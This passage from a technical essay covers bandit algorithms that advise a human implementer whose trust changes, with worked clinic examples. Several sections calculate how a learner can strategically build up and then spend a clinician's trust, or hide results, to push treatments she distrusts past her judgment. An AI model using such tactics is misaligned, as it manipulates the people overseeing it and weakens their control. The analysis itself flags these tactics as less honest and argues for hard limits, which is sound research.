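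Low trust could also persist under a rule based on results, because the clinician would see too few results to correct it. If she gives A instead of C, she does not find out what C would have done. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe a theoretical model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision-maker collects data on a machine's performance only when she acts. Even a rational decision-maker may then never learn how good the machine is and may keep overruling it.

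### Advice with a fixed chance of acceptance

Research on adherence-aware advice uses the same setup without the trust dynamics. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's model, the person follows the recommendation with a constant probability θ and otherwise acts on a baseline policy. This is Cai and Zhang's follow rule with t held constant. However often the learner recommends C, the clinician is no less likely to follow the next recommendation.

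Even so, the best decision may be a bad one to recommend if the clinician doesn't always follow recommendations. Suppose a new protocol cures 90% of patients who receive it at both of two visits, but none who receive it at one visit and A at the other. A at both visits cures 50%. If the clinician follows half the recommendations, a patient who starts the new protocol has a 45% chance of a cure and would have been better off on A. The learner should recommend the new protocol only if the clinician follows more than five-ninths of its recommendations.

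This depends on the visits being linked. In a bandit, where each round stands alone, a constant θ never changes which arm is best to recommend. The best recommendation can change if the probability of following differs between arms, as in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023). Suppose the clinician follows 20% of recommendations of C and 90% of recommendations of B, and gives A otherwise. Recommending C then adds 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 recoveries per patient and recommending B adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so B is the better recommendation even though C is a much better treatment. Such differences are realistic, since people may ignore recommendations that contradict their opinions, as shown by earlier work cited in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023).

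Chen, Li and colleagues also let the learner defer, which means giving no advice and leaving the decision to the person. In one version, each piece of advice carries a small penalty, so the learner defers unless its advice would make enough of a difference. Cai and Zhang's learner has to recommend something in every round. If it could defer, it might avoid some of the recommendations that reduce trust in it.

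People may refuse a recommendation for reasons other than distrust. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time. Overriding reduced profitability by 5.8% on average, but it raised profits on products in their growth stage, probably because the tool had little past data on them and the merchants knew more. In Cai and Zhang's model, the implementer refuses at random, given her trust level, so she is no more likely to refuse when she knows something the learner does not.

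### Self-interested users and fiduciary limits

In models of incentivised exploration, people refuse out of self-interest. In *Exploration and Persuasion*, Slivkins (2024) describes a model in which a new person arrives in each round, receives a message from the learner, chooses an arm and leaves. She knows how the learner operates but sees no earlier results, and she picks the arm with the higher expected reward given the message. Left to themselves, people explore too little, because exploring would lower their own expected reward and mostly benefit later arrivals.

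The learner's advantage is that it has seen everyone's results. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) gives an example with two arms whose payoffs are unknown but never change. Arm 1 pays an amount equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Arm 2 pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The first person chooses arm 1 because its expected payoff is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for arm 2. If arm 1 pays 0.6 and everyone can see this, nobody will ever try arm 2.

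A scheme like the one Kremer and colleagues introduced in 2014 gets both arms tried within three rounds. The learner hides the first result and recommends arm 2 to the second person if arm 1 paid less than 0.8. She can infer only that arm 1 pays between 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 on average. Arm 2 has the same expected payoff, and people in the model comply when indifferent. If arm 1 paid more than 0.8, the learner recommends arm 2 to the third person instead. The third person also gets this recommendation if the second person tried arm 2 and it paid 1. She can't tell which happened, and on average she does better by complying.

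*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour and Slivkins, 2015) shows how to convert any bandit algorithm into one whose recommendations people have an incentive to follow, while increasing regret by only a constant factor. The method relies on the learner knowing more than the people it advises. In a variant of the two-arm example, each person has a 50% chance of having privately seen all the past results. Once arm 1 has yielded more than 0.4, anyone who knows this will refuse to try arm 2, and the learner cannot tell who knows. Chakarov and colleagues prove that messages other than direct recommendations can still produce enough exploration in this case, but that no policy can in some other cases.

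Each person in these models receives at most one recommendation, so no one has a trust level that could fall. The people also reason about why the learner recommends an arm, whereas Cai and Zhang's implementer reacts only to the arm itself. She responds the same way whether the learner is experimenting on her patient or has strong evidence for C.

People may distrust a learner that hides its results to make them explore. *Fiduciary Bandits* (Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2019) therefore forbids any recommendation whose expected reward, given the learner's information, is lower than that of the default arm, which is the arm the person would have chosen alone.

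They illustrate this with three arms whose payoffs are fixed but unknown, with expected values of 15, 10 and 5. The first arm is the default. If it pays 12, the learner can never try the others, because both have lower expected payoffs. If it pays 8, the learner may try the second arm, but the strict version of the rule forbids the third, whose expected payoff is 5. A looser version applies the test to the expected payoff of the learner's random choice as a whole, so the learner can recommend the second arm with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.4, which gives exactly 8 in expectation.

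In the worst cases that Bahar and colleagues construct, even the looser protection rule divides the achievable average reward by a factor that grows with the number of possible payoffs. The loss is small in milder cases. For example, an unrestricted learner earns at most 8/7 as much as a restricted one when the other arms all have the same evenly spread payoffs and the default is expected to be only slightly better before any arm is tried.

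The fiduciary rule limits recommendations according to expected rewards, whereas a trust set may reflect only habit. The rule would let a learner recommend C as soon as its evidence put C's expected recovery rate at or above A's, even if the clinician had never trusted C. It would also let the learner recommend A to 500 patients just to build her trust, because she would have given them A anyway. Bahar and colleagues define a stricter standard, the "delegate", under which the learner must always recommend the arm that looks best on its own evidence. A delegate with good evidence for C could not withhold it from those 500 patients to gain influence over later ones.

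## How a learner loses or keeps the implementer's trust

Good advice has no effect in the rounds when the implementer ignores it. Cai and Zhang therefore split regret into two parts, one for the recommendations she follows and one for the rounds in which she acts on her own policy:

Regret(H) = expected sum over rounds h = 1, …, H of [ tₕ × ( r(best) − r(recommended) ) + ( 1 − tₕ ) × ( r(best) − r(own) ) ]

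Here tₕ is her trust level in round h, r(recommended) is the mean reward of the arm the learner recommends, and r(own) is the mean reward of what she would do alone.

Suppose the clinician now trusts A, B and C, so her trust set contains the best protocol, as the model requires. Her own policy is still A. If her trust is 0.75 and the learner recommends B, the first part adds 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 lost recoveries and the second adds 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

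In an ordinary bandit, t is always 1 and only the first part exists. The learner cannot change the second part in the current round, because it depends on trust that earlier recommendations earned or lost. Unless the implementer's own policy is as good as the best arm, regret can be sublinear only if t approaches 1.

### How UCB loses trust

Cai and Zhang's Theorem 1 gives a problem on which UCB's regret is at least cH/√(ln H), for some constant c > 0 and all sufficiently long horizons H. This bound grows almost linearly, since √(ln H) is only 3.7 at a million rounds and 4.6 at a billion.

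The problem has 260 arms and a horizon of H rounds. Arm 260 has a mean reward of 1/(3√(ln H + 1)), and the other 259 arms have half that. The implementer trusts only arm 260, and her own policy picks arm 259 or arm 260 with equal probability. When H is one billion, the mean reward is about 0.072 for arm 260 and 0.036 for the others, so her own policy has an expected regret of 0.018 per round. A learner with this information would recommend arm 260 every time. Her trust would climb from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, and total regret would be about 0.4.

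UCB has to try the arms first, and 259 of the 260 reduce the implementer's trust. The problem is so bad for UCB because it gets results for 258 of the arms only when she follows its advice. When she ignores a recommendation, UCB gets another result for one of the other two, arm 259 or arm 260. UCB favours arms with little data, so it keeps recommending the 258. Each such recommendation makes her less likely to follow the next one, so the data on them stay scarce.

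The proof divides the horizon into three phases:

1. For the first 256 ln H rounds (about 5,300 when H is a billion), the proof assumes nothing about trust except that it is at most 1.
2. Up to round 1,024 ln H (about 21,200), some arms still have the highest possible score. In Cai and Zhang's version of UCB the bonus is 2√(ln H / n), so an arm that she has played at most 4 ln H times has a bonus of at least 1, and scores are capped at 1. There have not been enough rounds for more than 255 of the 258 arms to pass 4 ln H plays, which leaves at least three with the top score. Arm 260 can at best tie with them, so UCB recommends it with probability at most 1/4. Trust follows the share of recommendations that came from the trust set, and by the start of this phase it is very likely to be below 1/3.
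3. From then on, UCB very probably never recommends arm 260 again. Her own policy has given that arm at least 28 times as many plays as the least-tried arm, so its bonus is less than a fifth as large, and its higher mean reward is too small to make up the difference. Trust falls in proportion to 1/h.

With a billion rounds, the trust levels add up to no more than about 125,000, so the implementer follows at most about one recommendation in 8,000. The resulting regret is about 17.9 million, roughly what it would be if she ignored the learner altogether. The few recommendations she follows in the third phase slightly increase the regret, because they are all for arms with a lower average reward than her own policy. By a rough calculation, UCB's regret would be only about 600,000 if she followed every recommendation.

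The √(ln H) comes from the rewards in this problem, which shrink as the horizon grows. If arm 260 had a fixed advantage, the neglected arms would eventually collect enough data for UCB to detect it, but that could take extremely long. Suppose trust is 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and every later recommendation is for an untrusted arm. By round h, the implementer will have followed, on average, another 100 × ln(h/1,000) recommendations. That number reaches 300 around round 20,000 and 1,000 only around round 22 million.

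UCB would work well if the implementer trusted every arm, because any recommendation would then raise her trust, so Theorem 1 does not show that UCB usually fails. The theorem also has little bearing on short horizons. Over a million rounds, UCB would lose about 43,000 on this problem even if she followed all its advice, because 260 arms are too many to sort out in that time. Falling trust cuts the loss to about 22,000, since her own policy is better than UCB's experiments. Following UCB faithfully would be better on this problem only if the horizon exceeded about 20 million rounds.

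### Finding the trust set first

Cai and Zhang's remedy, trust-aware UCB, identifies which arms the implementer trusts before searching for the best one. In the first stage, the learner recommends each arm 2m times in a row and records how often she follows the recommendation in the first m rounds and in the second m. If she trusts the arm, her trust in the learner grows during the block and she follows more often in the second half; otherwise, she follows less often.

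Suppose the learner has tested nine arms, of which the implementer trusts one, and is now testing a tenth. If the implementer trusts the tenth arm, she follows about 13.5% of the recommendations in the first half and 17.9% in the second. If she doesn't trust it, she follows about 10.8% in the first half and 10.3% in the second. The learner keeps the arm if she follows at least as high a percentage of recommendations in the second half as in the first.

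This comparison is unreliable when trust is already close to 0 or 1. If the implementer has trusted none of the arms so far, her trust is near 0 and another untrusted arm can hardly lower it, so chance could decide the comparison. The learner then keeps the k-th arm only if the following rate rises by at least 1/(5k). If she has trusted all of them, her trust is near 1 and can hardly rise, so the learner keeps the arm unless the rate falls by more than 1/(5k). The first arm has no history, and her trust quickly moves towards 1 or 0. For that arm, the learner checks whether the two following rates add up to at least 1/2.

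In stage two, the learner runs UCB on the arms it has kept. If it has identified them correctly, every recommendation raises the implementer's trust, t = α/(α + β). Each round adds 1 to α and leaves β unchanged, so 1 − t shrinks in proportion to 1/h. Recovery can still be slow. If she trusts two arms out of ten, her trust is 0.2 when stage one ends, and it reaches 0.9 only when the total number of rounds is eight times the length of stage one.

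Theorem 2 bounds the regret of this algorithm by

C₁ √( K H ln H ) + C₂ K⁴ (ln H)²

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that do not depend on K or H. The first term is the usual cost of UCB. The second is the cost of trust. Stage one takes a number of rounds of order K⁴ ln H, and the further factor of ln H covers the rounds in stage two when she still acts on her own policy.

Theorem 3 shows that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(KH). The proof compares two problems with the same trust set and own policy. In the first, arm 1 is better than every other arm by a small amount Δ. At least one of the other arms gets no more than H/(K − 1) plays on average, and in the second problem that arm is better than arm 1 by Δ. If Δ is about √(K/H), the learner cannot reliably distinguish the two problems from so few plays. Its regret on one of them must therefore be about ΔH = √(KH).

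Ordinary bandits have the same lower bound, and Cai and Zhang conclude that the trust issue does not make the problem more complex. This holds only when the horizon is long enough to make the K⁴ term negligible. They put that horizon at order K⁷ (ln H)³, or about 170 billion rounds with ten arms, ignoring constants. The conclusion also assumes that the implementer trusts a best arm, because stage two never recommends an arm that failed the test.

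Cai and Zhang also ran a simulation with ten arms, with mean rewards evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.5. The implementer trusted arms 9 and 10, and her own policy chose between them at random. UCB's regret, averaged over 100 runs, grew linearly, and in a typical run her trust in it fell to almost zero. The two-stage algorithm kept trust high after its initial stage, and its regret was comparable to the regret UCB has when the implementer follows every recommendation.

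The simulated implementer did well without help. Her policy earned 0.475 per round against a best possible 0.5, so losing her trust reduced the reward by about 5% of the achievable maximum. The simulation did not include a case in which her own policy was poor and losing her trust greatly reduced the reward.

### How long stage one lasts

The algorithm sets m at 30K³ ln H. Stage one therefore takes 2mK = 60K⁴ ln H rounds. With ten arms and a horizon of a million, that is about 8.3 million rounds, so the learner would run out of time before it finished testing. A longer horizon lengthens stage one as well, but only through the logarithm, so stage two does begin if the horizon is long enough:

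| Number of arms | Shortest horizon with a stage two |
|---|---|
| 4 | about 186,000 rounds |
| 10 | about 9.65 million rounds |
| 260 | about 8 trillion rounds |

The last row is the problem from Theorem 1, which Cai and Zhang use to show that UCB fails. With a billion rounds, the learner would spend all of them recommending arm 1, because testing each arm takes about 22 billion recommendations. The implementer does not trust arm 1, so her trust in the learner would fall to almost nothing and regret would again be about 17.9 million. Cai and Zhang's own algorithm does no better than UCB on this problem until the horizon is thousands of times longer.

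The description of the simulation gives the arms, rewards, trust set and own policy, but not the value of m. With m set by the stated formula, trust could have recovered only if the simulation ran for more than 9.65 million rounds, so either it ran that long or it used a smaller m.

A much smaller m would have been enough for that simulation. With m = 1,000, the test would pick out arms 9 and 10 more than 99% of the time, and stage one would take 20,000 rounds. The formula gives an m of about 414,000 at a horizon of a million rounds because it has to cover every possible trust set. The earlier example, with one trusted arm among the first nine, needs a much larger m than the simulation. If the implementer does not trust the tenth arm either, the learner has to detect a drop from 10.8% to 10.3%, which takes about 55,000 recommendations in each half to do reliably.

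Much of this testing seems avoidable. In that example, a trusted arm would raise the following rate by 4.4 percentage points and an untrusted one would lower it by about 0.6, so a threshold of zero is much closer to the result for an untrusted arm. A threshold halfway between the two, at about 1.9 points, would need only about 4,000 recommendations per half. The learner can calculate this threshold for each test from the number of arms that have passed so far. By the same reasoning, m would need to grow only with K² ln H instead of K³ ln H. Cai and Zhang say it is unclear whether the K⁴ term is inherent in the problem or results from their algorithm and proof, and they leave improving it to future work.

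### The patients in stage one

Stage one recommends untrusted arms on purpose, and it takes no account of what happens to the patients. Take a clinic with 200,000 patients whose clinician trusts A, B and C but not D. The formula gives an m of about 23,400, so the learner recommends D about 47,000 times. The number of patients who receive D depends on when the learner tests it:

- If D comes last, the clinician's trust is near 1 when the test begins and is still 0.75 when it ends. About 40,000 patients receive D.
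- If D comes first, her trust collapses at once and about 10 patients receive it.

If the clinician always followed its recommendations, ordinary UCB would give D to at most about 200 patients. At one case of kidney damage for every twenty patients on D, the trust-aware algorithm would cause about 2,000 cases if it tested the protocols in the first order. The hospital could avoid most of these cases by having the learner start with the suspect protocols. But if the clinician trusted D, testing it first would give it to nearly all of those 47,000 patients.

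The learner could also stop recommending D once the results were clearly bad. Whether she trusts a protocol no longer matters once the learner has good evidence that one she does trust is better. But Algorithm 1 ignores rewards during stage one and discards those tens of thousands of results before stage two. Under the fiduciary rule of Bahar and colleagues, the learner would have to stop recommending D as soon as D's expected reward fell below A's.

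So the method protects the learner's influence but does not prevent harm, which takes hard safety limits like those discussed in a later section.

### If trust fades or recovers

Stage one is so long partly because the clinician in this model gives every past recommendation equal weight, however old it is. People may not do this. *Iterative Recommendations based on Monte Carlo Sampling and Trust Estimation* (2025), which models drivers who receive route advice, cites earlier findings that people update their trust by a weighted average in which recent experience counts more. In its own model, the size of each update also varies with the driver's regret about the route.

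In a simplified version, each recommendation moves trust 5% of the way towards 1 if the arm is in the trust set, and 5% of the way towards 0 if it isn't. After 1,000 recommendations of untrusted arms, 27 recommendations of trusted ones would restore trust to 0.75. Under Cai and Zhang's rule, reaching that level would take 3,002.

Fading memory wouldn't help UCB. If the implementer's trust started at 0.5 and UCB then recommended only arms she didn't trust, she would follow only about ten of those recommendations, however long the run lasted. UCB would never get enough data on those arms, so it would keep recommending them. Fading memory would help a learner that tests for trust, though. A hundred recommendations of the same arm would bring her trust within 0.01 of 0 or 1, whatever had happened before, so the learner could test ten arms in about a thousand rounds.

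The closest later result with a regret guarantee also lets the effects of advice fade. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, model a patient who uses an app that can recommend one treatment a day. The patient has an engagement level x, which changes from day to day:

next x = a × x + b (if the app recommends a treatment) + c (if the patient does it) + noise

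The persistence a is below 1. The effects b and c differ between treatments and can be positive or negative, because a recommendation can be a burden and doing the treatment can be tiring or habit-forming. The probability that the patient follows a recommendation rises with x along an S-shaped curve.

Suppose a = 0.9, b = −0.2 and c = 0, there is no noise, and the patient follows half of all recommendations when x is 0. Daily recommendations push x towards −2, where the patient follows about 12% of them. If the app then stays silent for three weeks, the rate recovers to about 45%, whereas Cai and Zhang's learner cannot regain trust by staying silent.

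Engagement in this model stays within fixed bounds, so the probability of following a recommendation never drops below a positive minimum. The learner therefore keeps receiving data on the actions it recommends, and the collapse in Theorem 1 cannot happen. Pulick and colleagues prove that their algorithm, UCB-BOLD, has regret of order √H up to logarithmic factors. They tested it on synthetic patients based on data from a trial that aimed to reduce sitting at work. In the worst cases its regret was a half to a third of the next-best method's, though simpler methods were good enough for some types of patient.

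Pulick and colleagues' learner observes the engagement level directly, which is an important advantage over Cai and Zhang's. They justify this by pointing out that such apps commonly ask patients to report on themselves in daily check-ins, but a clinician might be less willing to rate her trust in an algorithm before every prescription.

In other models, staying silent is a more deliberate choice. In *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace*, the system gives advice only when a worker's measured loss of health exceeds a threshold, and even then only with a certain probability. It can adjust both over time.

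Cai and Zhang name reinforcement learning, where actions also affect later situations, as a direction for future work. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet already model this setting with a constant chance that the person accepts the advice. So do Chen, Li and colleagues, whose learning algorithms have convergence guarantees. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a more flexible model, in which a person can respond to advice with any action, with probabilities that depend on the advice and the situation. For example, a driver told to accelerate gently may accelerate a little harder. But those probabilities do not depend on earlier advice, so the model does not capture how a system loses trust.

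Balepur and colleagues combine reinforcement learning with changing trust in simulated communities. They compared an organisation that ignores residents' trust, one that knows each resident's initial trust, and one that estimates it. When the organisation gave equal weight to saving resources and serving residents, the one that estimated trust improved fairness and trust the most, though it was less successful by its own measure. They suggest that this is because its estimates were conservative. They give no regret bound, and none of these models combines hidden, changing trust with sequential decisions and a guarantee on regret.

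### When the implementer knows more

Theorem 2 treats every round in which the implementer acts on her own policy as a potential loss. This is correct in Cai and Zhang's model, because her own policy can never earn more on average than the best single arm. But a clinician who examines each patient may do better than the best single arm.

*What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?* (Della Penna, 2026) gives an example with two treatments, in which each patient responds to exactly one and half of the patients need each. The clinician can see which treatment a patient needs, but the learner cannot. If the learner controlled treatment directly, its best policy would cure half the patients. If it instead made a recommendation that left the choice to the clinician, all of them would recover.

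In the regret formula, r(best) would be 0.5 and r(own) would be 1, so each round in which she ignored the learner would reduce regret by 0.5. A learner that succeeded in raising her trust to 1 would halve the recovery rate.

Della Penna argues that designers should decide what the learner should achieve before they choose an algorithm. It could aim to get the best results from its recommendations, including when people override them, or to learn which treatment would be best if someone could assign it directly. These aims coincide when people follow every recommendation, but otherwise they can favour different advice. Standard algorithms can fail at the second aim even when nobody's trust changes. Della Penna cites Kallus's proof that they cannot in general achieve sublinear regret with respect to the best treatment when people do not always take the one assigned to them.

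A hospital whose clinicians will keep making the decisions has reason to prefer the first aim. Before adopting a trust-building algorithm, it could compare the recovery rates of patients whose clinicians followed the advice with those of similar patients whose clinicians did not. If the second group does better, the hospital should find out what the clinicians know before trying to get them to follow the advice more often.

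## What regret means when the best action is not approved

The best single arm is too low a standard for regret when a clinician knows more than the learner, because she can beat it. It is too high when the hospital approves only A and B and another arm is best, because no permitted choice can match it. In both cases, a regret figure can be correct and still mislead a reader who does not know its comparator.

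### Three comparators

The clinic has three natural comparators. The best arm overall is C, with a mean reward of 0.9. The best approved arm is B, with 0.6. The clinician's own policy is A, with 0.5.

Suppose the hospital runs UCB on only A and B for 1,000 patients. By the same rough calculation as before, which holds every average at its true mean, about 250 patients receive A, 750 receive B, and about 575 recover. Regret is then 325 against C, 25 against B and −75 against A. The −75 means the learner did better than the clinician would have done alone, so the hospital gained by installing it. The regret of 25 against B measures how well the learner learned, given the arms it had.

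The regret against C splits into two parts:

Regret against the best arm = H × cost of approval + regret against the best approved arm

The cost of approval is the gap between the best arm and the best approved arm, here 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 per round. The split is simple bookkeeping and holds for every algorithm. But the two parts grow at very different rates:

| Patients | Regret against B | H × cost of approval | Regret against C |
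|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 300 | 325 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 3,000 | 3,088 |
| 100,000 | 173 | 30,000 | 30,173 |

A better algorithm can reduce only the first column of losses. A learner that knew from the first day that B was the best approved protocol would still have a regret of 30,000 against C after 100,000 patients. Wu and colleagues say that an agent with linear regret has failed to learn. By that standard, this learner has failed, although it learned everything its approved set allowed. A hospital that reports regret should therefore report the two parts separately, since the committee that set the limit is responsible for one and the algorithm for the other.

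Limiting the arms also makes learning faster, which sometimes saves more recoveries than the limit loses. Suppose the best unapproved protocol had a mean of 0.61 instead of 0.9, and the hospital had also ruled out twenty protocols that each cure one patient in ten. With the limit, the hospital would lose 0.01 recoveries per patient, or 10 over 1,000 patients. Without it, UCB would give each of the twenty bad protocols to at least one patient, losing 20 × 0.51 = 10.2 recoveries from those trials alone. Over a long enough horizon, the limit loses more recoveries than it saves, because the loss from the limit grows in proportion to H, while the loss from trying bad arms grows only with the logarithm of H.

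A confined learner has no data on C, so it can't estimate the regret added by the approval requirement, only bound it. No protocol can cure more than 100% of patients, so once the learner has established that B cures 60%, the added regret is at most 0.4 per round. A tighter bound requires outside evidence.

The split also assumes that the learner knows exactly which arms it may use. If it has to learn this from data, it loses further reward by avoiding safe arms it has not yet certified. A later section covers this loss.

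### A mistaken ban or an incomplete reward

A cost of approval of 0.3 may mean that the hospital made a mistake, in which case C is better and the limit results in 300 fewer recoveries for every 1,000 patients. Or the limit may protect something that the reward leaves out.

Suppose C permanently damages the kidneys of one patient in 50. Over 1,000 patients, the ban then prevents 20 cases of kidney damage but loses 300 recoveries, or 15 recoveries per case. The ban is right if the hospital considers a case of kidney damage worse than 15 lost recoveries. If the reward included the damage at the hospital's valuation, B would then be the best arm overall, and requiring approval would not lower the best achievable reward. For example, if each case counted as 20 lost recoveries, C would be worth 0.9 − 20/50 = 0.5 per patient, less than B's 0.6.

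Regret is 300 under both readings, so it can't be used to tell which one is right. The committee can still use it to work out the trade-off that the ban implies. If the committee keeps the ban knowing both figures, it is acting as if a case of kidney damage is at least as bad as 15 lost recoveries, and its members can ask themselves whether they believe that. If they can't name anything that the reward omits, the more plausible reading is that the ban is a mistake.

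### Why "no extra cost" needs Assumption 1

Assumption 1, that the clinician trusts a best arm, lets Cai and Zhang conclude that trust adds no complexity to the problem. When the trust set contains a best arm, staying within the set does not reduce the highest expected reward available.

The assumption fails in the clinic. Trust-aware UCB would identify A and B as the clinician's trust set and never recommend C again. Her trust would approach 1, she would soon give B to nearly everyone, and regret against C would settle at 0.3 per round. The proof of Theorem 2 still works if the best trusted arm replaces the best arm as the comparator, so the algorithm would keep its guarantee against B but lose its guarantee against C.

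This algorithm stays inside the trust set, but the model does not require it to. A learner can recommend C and lose some trust, and one that did so at the right time could do better than 0.6.

### Spending trust on C

The following calculation of how much the learner could gain uses the equations of Cai and Zhang's model and is not a published theorem. It assumes that the learner already knows the mean rewards, the trust set and the own policy, and that the horizon is long.

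Recommending C, the best protocol, every time earns 0.5 per patient in the long run, because her trust falls towards zero and she gives nearly everyone A. Always recommending B earns more, at 0.6 per patient.

A steady mixture does better. If the learner recommends C for a fixed share p of patients and B for the rest, her trust settles at 1 − p. When she follows a recommendation, B adds 0.1 to what A would have earned and C adds 0.4. The average reward is therefore

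0.5 + (1 − p) × ( 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.4p ),

which is greatest at p = 1/3, where it equals 0.633.

The order of the recommendations matters even more. Wherever the learner recommends C and then B, swapping the two raises the total reward. Trust afterwards is the same, because it depends only on the counts, but C now comes when trust is higher, and C gains more from trust than B does. The best schedule therefore puts all the recommendations of B first and all those of C last.

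Let x be the share of rounds that the learner spends on B. Her trust is close to 1 for almost all of that phase, so it adds 0.1x to the average. Once the learner switches to C, her trust is the share of all recommendations so far that were for B. When a share s of the horizon has passed, that is x/s. Adding up 0.4 × x/s from s = x to s = 1 gives 0.4x ln(1/x), and the average reward is

0.5 + 0.1x + 0.4x ln(1/x).

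The slope of this expression is 0.1 + 0.4 ln(1/x) − 0.4, which is zero when ln(1/x) = 3/4. So the best x is about 0.47, and the average reward there is 0.689.

| Recommendations | Patients who receive C | Recoveries per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Always C | almost none | 0.500 |
| Always B | none | 0.600 |
| C for one patient in three, B for the others | 22% | 0.633 |
| B for the first 47%, then C | 35% | 0.689 |

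These figures are accurate even when the horizon is not very long. With 1,000 patients and Cai and Zhang's starting counts, the last schedule produces about 688 recoveries.

By the same calculation, the share of patients who receive C on the learner's recommendation is x ln(1/x). Its maximum is 1/e, or about 37%, at x = 1/e, and no schedule can exceed this however long the horizon. Even a learner with full information therefore loses at least 0.9 − 0.689 = 0.211 per patient against C. No algorithm can have sublinear regret against C in this clinic, so Cai and Zhang's result requires Assumption 1.

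A learner can exceed a soft limit by accumulating trust, but not a hard one. If the hospital forbids C, the learner can earn at most 0.6.

The soft limit looks better for a good protocol such as C, but the same calculation applies to D. If a learner wrongly believed that D was excellent, it could build up trust with B and then get D to as many as 37% of patients. The clinician's distrust of D would slow this but not prevent it, so a hospital that wants to keep D away from patients needs a hard limit.

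Under this schedule, the learner gives B to nearly half the patients to build up influence for later, even though it has already learned that C is better. Showing the clinician the evidence for C would be more honest. If it persuaded her to add C to her trust set, it would also be far more valuable, because the average would approach 0.9. The model doesn't include this possibility, since her trust set never changes.

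### If trust fades

Saving trust for later works in this model because old recommendations never lose their weight. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) studies a similar problem in which old recommendations do lose weight. A seller of refurbished phones knows which ones are faulty and can either admit the faults or lie. Buyers see a public score for the seller's honesty that gives recent outcomes more weight, and a higher score makes them more willing to believe that a phone is good. A lie lowers the score only if somebody detects it.

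Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that when the seller's score adjusts slowly, no plan earns more in the long run than keeping the score at one well-chosen level. Repeatedly building up a high score and exploiting it gains nothing extra. Credibility in effect has a price that depends only on the current score, so rebuilding the score costs the seller as much as running it down earned.

Their argument holds approximately for the clinic if the clinician's trust t fades as in the earlier example, moving 5% of the way towards 1 after each recommendation of B and 5% of the way towards 0 after each recommendation of C. The main part of the average reward is then 0.5 + 0.4t − 0.3t². Its maximum, at t = 2/3, is 0.633, the value of the steady mixture. Running trust down adds at most three recoveries in total, however many patients the clinic treats. A well-timed schedule can also gain a little on every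 patient, because trust moves in noticeable steps. Repeating B, B, C, for instance, earns about 0.635, but no schedule can earn more than about 0.641 in the long run. Most of the increase from 0.633 to 0.689 therefore depends on a clinician who remembers her whole history with the learner and weights all of it equally. The evidence that people weight recent experience more heavily makes a figure close to 0.633 more realistic.

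Arcaklioglu and Eksin also found exceptions in their simulations. Cycles helped when demand was seasonal, and keeping to one strategy for longer helped when switching was costly. A learner might likewise build trust in summer if C were useful mainly in winter.

The seller profits from managing the score only because buyers take it at face value. In the main example, the seller makes a sale in about 42% of periods against such buyers, compared with 30% against buyers who allow for undetected lies. Against the latter, the seller's best plan is either always to be honest or always to lie. Similarly, a clinician who worked out that the learner recommended B mainly to earn credit might stop giving it credit for B. The calculation for the clinic assumes that she keeps giving it.

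### Approval that varies from round to round

Approved sets often change for reasons unrelated to the learner. Suppose the hospital allows C only when a specialist is on duty, which is the case for 40% of patients. Measuring regret against C in every round would include losses the learner could not avoid when no specialist was on duty, while using B as the benchmark throughout would leave out the losses from not choosing C when it was allowed.

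Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma (2010) study this problem in *Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits*, where they call unavailable arms "asleep". They measure regret against the best ordering of the arms, a policy that ranks the arms by mean reward and always takes the highest-ranked one available. In the clinic, this policy chooses C when the specialist is on duty and B otherwise, for an average reward of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 per patient. The approval requirement now lowers the expected reward by 0.3 when the specialist is off duty and by nothing otherwise, an average reduction of 0.18.

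Their algorithm, AUER, is a small change to UCB. It tries any arm that becomes available for the first time, and otherwise plays the available arm with the highest upper confidence bound. When each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution, its regret against the best ordering is at most about

66 ln H × ( sum of 1/gap over neighbouring arms in the ordering ).

Neighbouring gaps matter because the hospital might offer only A and B on some days, so this learner needs to know which of the two is better. An ordinary bandit learner doesn't, because it can always choose C. The gaps in the clinic are 0.3 between C and B, 0.1 between B and A, and 0.3 between A and D, so the bound is about 1,100 ln H. This is more than the number of patients until H reaches roughly 10,000, so the bound guarantees little for a small clinic. However, Kleinberg and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on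 the bound by more than a constant factor, provided the means stay away from 0 and 1.

The guarantee holds for any sequence of approved sets, but it requires stable rewards. Kleinberg and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm that learns a consistent ordering can have low regret if rewards can also change arbitrarily.

Nguyen and Mehta (2024), in *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits*, handle this harder case with a less demanding comparator. They compare the learner with one arm at a time, counting only the rounds in which that arm was available. If at most M of the K arms are available in each round, their algorithm keeps this regret to at most order √( M H ln K ) for every arm, which is close to the best possible.

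Regret bounds against this comparator are weak for arms that the overseer seldom approves. With four protocols and 10,000 patients, the bound is about 235, ignoring constants. If the hospital approved C for only 200 patients, the learner could choose badly for all 200 and still satisfy the bound. Nguyen and Mehta prove that every algorithm with the best overall regret rate has some arm whose regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds in which that arm is available. This matters most for a newly approved treatment, which has been available for few rounds and whose early results may decide whether it stays approved.

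### Approval that depends on past behaviour

The best-ordering comparator takes the sequence of approved sets as given. This is fair when the sets depend on a specialist's shifts, but an overseer may also withdraw approval because of something the learner did. Suppose the hospital approves all four protocols, the learner gives D to several patients, and the hospital then restricts it to A and B. B is now the best available protocol, so the learner adds no further regret by playing it, even though it lost access to C through its own conduct.

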